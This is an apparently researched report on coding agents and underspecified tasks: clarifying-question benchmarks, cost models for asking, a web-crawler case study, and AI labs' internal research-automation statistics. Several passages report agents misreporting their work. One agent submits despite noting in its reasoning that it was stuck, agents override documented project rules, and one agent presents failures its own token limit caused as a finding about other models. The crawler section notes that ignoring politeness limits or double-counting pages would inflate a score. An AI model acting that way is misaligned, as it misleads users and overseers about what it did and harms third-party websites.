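In a second test, the agents received either the complete or the short version of an issue and could decide whether to ask questions. Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the short issues when the prompt merely allowed questions, and on 18% when the prompt called asking critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With stronger encouragement, Llama asked unnecessary questions on more than 90% of the complete issues.

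The models also differed in what they asked. Sonnet 4 usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per issue about what it couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, used six questions to get about as much information, partly because it asked for details that were already in the code.

Agents do not always need to ask for information missing from an issue. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in SWE-bench Pro and ran agents on the incomplete versions to see how much the gaps mattered. Of the 100 incomplete tasks they kept, the agents failed 31 every time, had mixed results on 34, and reliably worked out what was missing in 35.

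| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success without a user | Success with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Success here means at least one of three attempts passed. GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking questions, but Sonnet 4.5 did better without help. Across the whole study, including non-coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any.

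### Facts that only the user knows

Agents do much worse when they cannot work out the missing facts on their own. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five "blockers" in each of 150 coding tasks. A blocker might be a missing default value, an ambiguous instruction or a pair of contradictory requirements. The answer is nowhere in the project, and there are too many possibilities to guess. Agents can get the answer only by asking a simulated colleague about that particular blocker.

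| Model | Success with all facts | Success when it must decide to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The agents asked useful questions but far too few of them, and the drop in success is so steep partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If a task has four blockers and an agent has a 35% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. Even with an 80% chance for each, it would do so only 41% of the time.

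The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, and they built on wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted a solution anyway.

### Facts that are already in the project

Asking the user doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries payments. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the reply was lost, so a module that simply retries will charge customers twice.

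In 56 of 100 real conversations with coding agents, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred 52% of them from the project itself.

The team's benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements, and the short instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can discover the rest by reading files or running the project. Its prompt tells it to treat the instruction as evidence, inspect the project and ask when necessary. If a submission fails, the simulated user describes a visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in total.

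| Model | Full instruction | Short instruction, first submission | Short instruction, after up to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

These figures count only tasks on which the agent met all five requirements. With the short instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol still met 49% of the individual requirements on its first submission, compared with 89% with the full instruction. The research tasks were also harder than the software tasks. On the software tasks alone, the eight strongest models met 56% to 81% as many requirements with the short instruction as with the full one.

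The share of requirements that agents met on the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points lower when they were told to do only what the user wrote. Making the agent write a plan first did not raise the success rate of any of the three models that tried it, because they often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

The team also read 100 failed runs, including some by much weaker models. In 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documentation with one of its own. In another 21, it ran the project and the output showed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. An agent therefore has to search the project and also act on what it finds.

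### Asking before or during the work

Requests for new software leave the most unspecified, because there is little existing code to consult. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A language model plays the client and answers the agent's questions using the complete requirements. The agent is instructed to clarify anything important, and its program has to pass every acceptance test.

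| Information the agent gets | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request only | 6% | 5% |
| Answers while writing the code | 26% | 13% |
| Answers before writing any code | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Luna failed 51 tasks after asking questions and 25 when given the complete requirements, so about half of the 51 failures were due to missing information and the rest to the difficulty of writing the program. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the study, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

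Agents stopped asking questions too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents also sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When the researchers later questioned them about the requirements the client had fully explained, they got 3% to 6% wrong.

Agents did worse when they could ask questions at any time. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed answers they received halfway through with their earlier assumptions, some of which were already in the code. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

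An agent that asks all its questions at the start can miss gaps that appear only after it has looked around. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. The SWE-Clar agents could also read the supplied files before asking. When a person is available at the start, the best order seems to be to read, then ask, then write code.

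*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a run. On tasks that used online tools, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned the true goal after 10% of the run, 50% if they learned it after 30%, and 40% if they never did. On code repair tasks with a missing rule, success fell more slowly, from 81% when agents learned the rule after 10% of the run to 68% after 90%, and was 56% when they never learned it. The samples were small, but the difference makes sense because a wrong goal can make all the earlier work useless, while a missing rule may affect only a few lines.

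When agents could choose whether to ask questions during office tasks, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through, too late for most questions about the goal to be useful.

### When a question is worth asking

Pu and colleagues describe an ideal agent as one that asks when the expected value of the answer exceeds the cost of getting it. In its simplest form, the rule is to ask if

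p × R > Q

where p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, R is the cost of redoing the work and Q is the cost of the question.

Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, the work would take two hours to redo, and a question would take the user five minutes to answer. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, which is more than five, so the agent should ask. With the same times, it should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 4%, since 0.04 × 120 is roughly five minutes.

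This treats an hour of the agent's time as equal to an hour of the user's, which may not be right. The gotree run cost about $18 an hour. At that price, two hours of rework cost $36, so a 30% chance of needing it has an expected cost of about $11. Asking takes five minutes of an engineer's time, which costs about $8 at $100 an hour, so it is still slightly cheaper. If the engineer would also need 20 minutes to notice the mistake and explain it, the expected cost of guessing rises to about $21, and asking is clearly cheaper.

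Some mistakes do far more harm than the time lost redoing the work. If a new payment module charges customers twice and nobody notices at first, the shop has to refund them and may lose some of them. An agent should therefore ask about payments, deleting data or security even when it is fairly sure of the answer, but seldom about minor choices such as the colour of a chart.

An agent should search the project before asking a question. For example, if a log file may contain the answer and takes a minute to read, the agent should read it first.

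On the incomplete SWE-bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked about 290 questions over 300 attempts and solved 22 more tasks than it did without a user, or about one extra task for every 13 questions. If each question takes a person five minutes to answer, each extra task takes about 65 minutes of their time. That saves time on a bug that would take a day to fix by hand, but not on one that would take half an hour.

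Agents adjust how much they ask to how available the user seems. On the online tool tasks, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy. It asked 266 questions when the user was waiting and 124 when the user was busy. Access to the user raised its progress score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Telling an agent how busy its user is may therefore help, although the agent still has the harder task of estimating its own chance of being wrong.

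### Why agents may ask too little

Companies train coding agents partly by giving them tasks with automatic tests and rewarding the programs that pass. If every training task is complete, asking a question can never raise the reward, so the agent has no reason to learn to do it. If a task is incomplete but nobody is there to answer questions, the best strategy is to guess. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks for giving the same score to an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly and one that asks about it.

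A reward for finishing doesn't have to discourage questions, however. If an agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and can ask someone who knows the answer, asking raises its chance of passing. But such training requires incomplete tasks and a real or simulated user to answer questions. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how they train their models, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

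Trinh and colleagues tried training Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question about a real blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under this rule, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being about a real blocker. At the end of each task, the model also received a reward based on the share of blockers it had found.

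After training on 120 tasks, the model found more blockers, asked a higher share of relevant questions and solved more of the 30 tasks the researchers had held back. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. But the method relies on tasks in which people have deliberately created the gaps and know the answers, whereas nobody in an ordinary project has a list of what the request left out.

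Other researchers study how agents should choose their questions. *Asking What Matters* (April 2026) measures how much different kinds of information affect success and uses the results to design training. *CONTRA* (2026) searches broadly for possible questions, then filters out unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it had the best balance between finding important questions and avoiding useless ones for all four agents in its tests. It also beat Claude Code and OpenHands running the same model. Its developers note that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions.

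### A crawler for a billion pages

Such judgement is still needed when the task includes a number to improve. In mid-2025, the programmer Andrew Chan used coding agents to build a web crawler, a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. The goal was to fetch a billion pages in about 24 hours. *Vibecoding a high performance system* reports that Chan wrote less than 4% of the roughly 32,000 changed lines by hand and that Claude Opus 4 wrote most of the rest.

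The throughput was easy to measure, and it rose enormously over eight designs:

| Design | Pages per second |
|---|---|
| One process with a PostgreSQL database | 20 |
| Seven processes with the Redis data store and files | 320 |
| Seven processes with Redis only | 400 |
| Twelve groups of processes on one machine | 1,000 |
| Twelve machines | 10,800 |

At 10,800 pages a second, a billion pages take about 26 hours. The last step multiplied throughput by almost 11 but used twelve times as many machines.

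The agents made it easy to try a design and discard it. Chan had little experience with these databases, yet tested all eight designs in just over a month, mostly on evenings and weekends. The agents were also good at explaining measurements. When a profile was full of calls to an unfamiliar function, Claude explained that the program was mostly waiting for the network. Chan added more workers, which made the crawler faster.

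The agents were less reliable at choosing a design. Chan's first specification set a target of 50 million pages a day on one machine but also called the project "educational". Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SQLite, a simple database that handles many simultaneous writes poorly, and defended the choice when Chan questioned it. Opus later suggested Redis as the better long-term option, but Chan picked PostgreSQL, which also proved unsuitable.

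Throughput also doesn't measure a crawler's politeness, which means not sending any website too many requests. If a crawler sends each site at most one request a minute, it can fetch only 1,440 pages a day from each and needs about 700,000 sites to reach a billion pages in a day. Ignoring the limit would be an easy way to raise the score, as would downloading the same page twice if the crawler counts both copies.

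Claude made both kinds of mistake. In one design, two workers could take the same address from the queue and both download it. In another, each site was supposed to belong to a single process, but Claude assigned the sites with a Python function that can give different results in different processes. Two processes could therefore have visited the same site without coordinating. Chan found such errors, which a throughput measurement would not have revealed, by checking the code regularly and running the crawler in small steps.

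Measurements were better at exposing waste. Gemini had added a useless step for cleaning up web pages, which halved the speed of page processing. It had also let the crawler collect cookies from every site, which slowly filled the memory and ended overnight runs. Claude had stored so many unnecessary fields that one set of records used twice the memory it needed.

Chan traced many of the agents' mistakes to incomplete prompts. In one case, Chan assumed that each process would have its own processor core but did not write this down, and had to explain the rule after the agent produced a different configuration.

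Chan wrote a deliberately vague prompt for the dashboards that showed the crawler's progress, admitting to not knowing the tools and ending with "Let's discuss before coding". One of the resulting charts labelled a count of errors as bytes, a mistake that harmed no website and was easy to fix.

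## Research work inside AI companies

AI companies use coding agents for much of their own research. Some tasks, such as making a training program faster, have a clear measure of success, while others, such as deciding which experiment to run next, do not. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how well their agents perform, and two outside organisations, Epoch AI and METR, have run their own checks.

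### A missing method and a missing goal

In *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Anthropic argues that Claude can take an underspecified engineering problem and work out how to solve it. People still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. Anthropic also writes that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals. It compares this with the tasks an employee receives over a career:

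- A new employee gets a specific job, such as repairing an export button.
- A more experienced employee gets a goal and finds the method, for example when a network slows down under heavy load.
- A senior employee decides what the team should build next quarter.

The network request doesn't mention a method, but anyone can check whether the network still slows down under load. This makes it similar to a well-specified performance task, which states what must improve and leaves the agent to find out how. The agents in Accelerate Bench, for example, weren't told which function to rewrite. The question about next quarter has no such check, so an agent could propose ten sensible products and still not know which one the company should build.

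Sometimes a task has a clear goal but doesn't define success. A researcher might ask an agent to find out whether a new training method works, without saying how large an improvement would matter or how many runs would be convincing. Two agents could each run the same experiment once, see a 1% gain, and reach opposite conclusions.

When a task doesn't specify a method, an agent can often find one by trial and error, because each attempt shows whether it is getting closer to the goal. Trial and error doesn't reveal a goal or standard that the task leaves out, so the agent has to get it from the person who asked or infer it from what it knows about the project.

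Anthropic's main example of an open-ended task left only the method unspecified. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

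The engineer gave almost no instructions, but Claude could tell whether it had succeeded by whether the job crashed. In a larger project from April, Claude could also measure its success, this time by the number of errors. It made more than 800 fixes, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

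### How Anthropic judged success

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. It describes these as problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

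The judge could therefore use the user's reactions as well as its own assessment of the work, which makes the figure more believable. But users correct only the mistakes they notice during the session. The maintainers in METR's study found serious faults in patches that had passed every test, and an engineer in a hurry may not read a patch as closely as they did.

Engineers also choose what to give Claude. If they learn which open-ended problems it handles well and give it more of those, its success rate rises even if the model stays the same. Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can cause short-term swings. A 50-point rise is too large to dismiss as one of these swings, but some of it may come from engineers choosing more suitable tasks.

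Anthropic also gave Claude agents a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The bottom of the score's fixed range was the weak model's own performance, and the top was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would close half of the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and working 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people together. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. As with Luu's regular-expression engine, a high score on the chosen measure did not show that the method worked elsewhere.

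Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion to be better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

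The researcher had made a poor choice at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose poorly at one moment in ten, a model with these two success rates would improve on their choices about 24% of the time. Its suggestions could be useful as a second opinion, but replacing the researcher's choices with them would usually make the investigation worse.

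Anthropic staff described similar limits in April, in a survey of 18 of them about Mythos Preview. The weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and taste, meaning a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Eighteen people are a small sample. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate estimates from people about their own use of AI. These objections matter less for a list of agents' weaknesses, because someone who has watched an agent misjudge priorities can report it without estimating a percentage.

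The survey and the 76% figure are consistent. An agent can solve most of the open-ended problems an engineer gives it during a coding session and still do badly when it has to manage a week of work and decide what is worth doing.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted the tasks by how long they would take a person, and relied partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude chose how to diagnose, repair and test a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer to decide whether to put the fix into use, which had wider consequences.

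### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require the system to choose its own research questions.

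OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work to see what its researchers delegate. It used Epoch AI's list of six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more of every type of work, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

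The share is small partly because OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. A decision to abandon an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for the next one takes a thousand lines. Another reason is that, according to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Agents have been especially useful for repairing the systems that researchers run experiments on. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Like Anthropic's crashing jobs, this work suits agents because a researcher can easily tell when an experiment runs again.

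OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines each session and sorts it by outcome, to estimate how often its agents succeed. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. From January to July, success rates generally rose at every level of difficulty.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate considerably. Suppose the classifier labels 45 of 100 sessions as clear successes, 30 as clear failures and 25 as uncertain. The published success rate would be 45 out of 75, or 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

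The excluded sessions may also differ from the rest. Confirming that an agent repaired a program is much easier than confirming that it picked a promising idea for an experiment, so the exclusion probably skews the figures towards well-specified tasks.

Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rate overstates how often agents completed such tasks alone. An intervention might correct a mistake or supply a requirement that the first request left out. Supplying a missing requirement would help even a perfect programmer, as the experiments on missing information showed.

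### From 23% to 46% in seven months

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, published in November, counts only tasks that agents completed without intervention. The estimates rose sharply at both task lengths:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method, so the November figures are not directly comparable with September's. It also warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they assign to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

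Agents' success rates vary widely with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code for model inference and serving. The overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. A researcher who delegated equal numbers of the two would see a rate of 52%, while one who delegated three monitoring tasks for every serving task would see about 66% with the same agent.

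Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Serving code is the software that receives users' requests, groups them into batches, divides them among machines and sends back the answers. It largely determines the throughput and latency users get.

OpenAI's category is broad enough to include serving code written to support a new model, add a feature or repair a fault, so the 25% is not a success rate for raising throughput alone. An agent could be good at speeding up existing serving code and poor at the other tasks, or the other way round.

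Serving code may be hard for agents because a faster version must still give the right answers, fit into the available memory and handle surges in traffic. Some problems appear only in real use, and the request may not mention them. In monitoring, an agent watches for signs of trouble that are mostly known in advance, such as an error measure that rises when it should fall. But the two kinds of task may also differ in length and difficulty, so differences in specification may not explain the whole gap.

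Researchers evidently find the agents useful. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. These figures don't show what researchers value the agents for.

In interviews conducted by OpenAI and reported by The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked about. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The agents therefore seem to be contributing more to ideas, although "helped" does not specify how much of each insight came from Codex.

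### Epoch AI's test on its own work

OpenAI and Anthropic used AI judges to measure success on tasks that their staff chose to delegate. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used human graders and chose tasks from its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October.

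For each task, Epoch has a rubric that lists what it would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of these items that its work meets. Epoch would be willing to hand over a task to a model that scored 100% on it. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65%.

Epoch tested newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre.

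A model that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because the items it meets may be the easy ones and somebody has to read the entire result to find the faults. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would reject or send back each of these pieces of work if an employee submitted it.

The test is also harder than a random sample of Epoch's work would be, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and it now partly automates that step. This is partly why no task in the test was fully successful.

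In the first round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style. The model still put too much information in its chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The examples reflected Epoch's standard, but the model had to infer that meeting it meant leaving information out.

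A mistake by GPT-6 Astra shows why a missing standard is a particular problem in research. The agent ran a small experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. The agent presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

The limit can change a result substantially. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the limit cuts off another 22, its accuracy appears to be 60%, but it is 77% on the 78 questions the model had room to answer. No program crashed and no test failed, so the agent could discover the error only by asking why so many answers were missing.

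Hong found related problems in November. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Liu and colleagues' circle-packing agent had also been ready to stop early, but it had a score to improve. A research plan has no score, so a first draft can look finished. To revise it, the agent has to notice that the question is dull or the main result is hard to find.

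Asking models to check their own work may not solve this, because they also rated their own output above better work by people. The same bias could affect Anthropic's Claude judge, particularly when the user's reactions don't show whether a session succeeded. Comparing a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of experienced engineers would show how large the effect is.

### How much of the measured progress is on well-specified tasks

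METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

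METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

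The interval understates the uncertainty. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, so if the 80% applies to the increase of 0.9, AI contributed about 0.7 and the rate without it would be about 1.2 times the old one. The 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement, because no comparison company was doing the same research without agents.

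Readers can't check much of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

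Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with a known way to check the answer, which is why METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Its measurements of time horizons have the same limit, because, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April, they use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Anthropic's essay cites these measurements as evidence that the length of task models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, from 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6. A 12-hour task of this kind can require less judgement than a one-hour meeting about what to build.

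Progress on less clearly specified work could be slower than these figures suggest, or just as fast. Anthropic's success rate on open-ended sessions nearly tripled in six months, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks than the leading models had a month earlier, although the tasks may have changed a little. These measurements are much rougher than a benchmark index. Nobody has yet published an equally careful estimate of how fast models are improving at choosing goals.

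### How much choosing goals slows research down

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research greatly even if it never develops good taste. The company believes most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting direction is only a few per cent of the work, people who spend most of their time on that and leave the rest to Claude can each direct far more work than before.

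By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup depends heavily on that share. If choosing directions takes 5% of the time in a research project and agents make everything else ten times faster, the project runs about 6.9 times as fast. If people also have to check the results, and direction and checking together take 30% of the time, the project runs only about 2.7 times as fast.

Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Staff also have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

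Research taste could matter less if experiments take less work to run, because a team can try ten ideas instead of arguing about which one to try. This works for small experiments, but large training runs still need thousands of chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove others. If a company has enough chips for only one large run this month, somebody still has to choose which one, even if an agent can prepare ten equally well.
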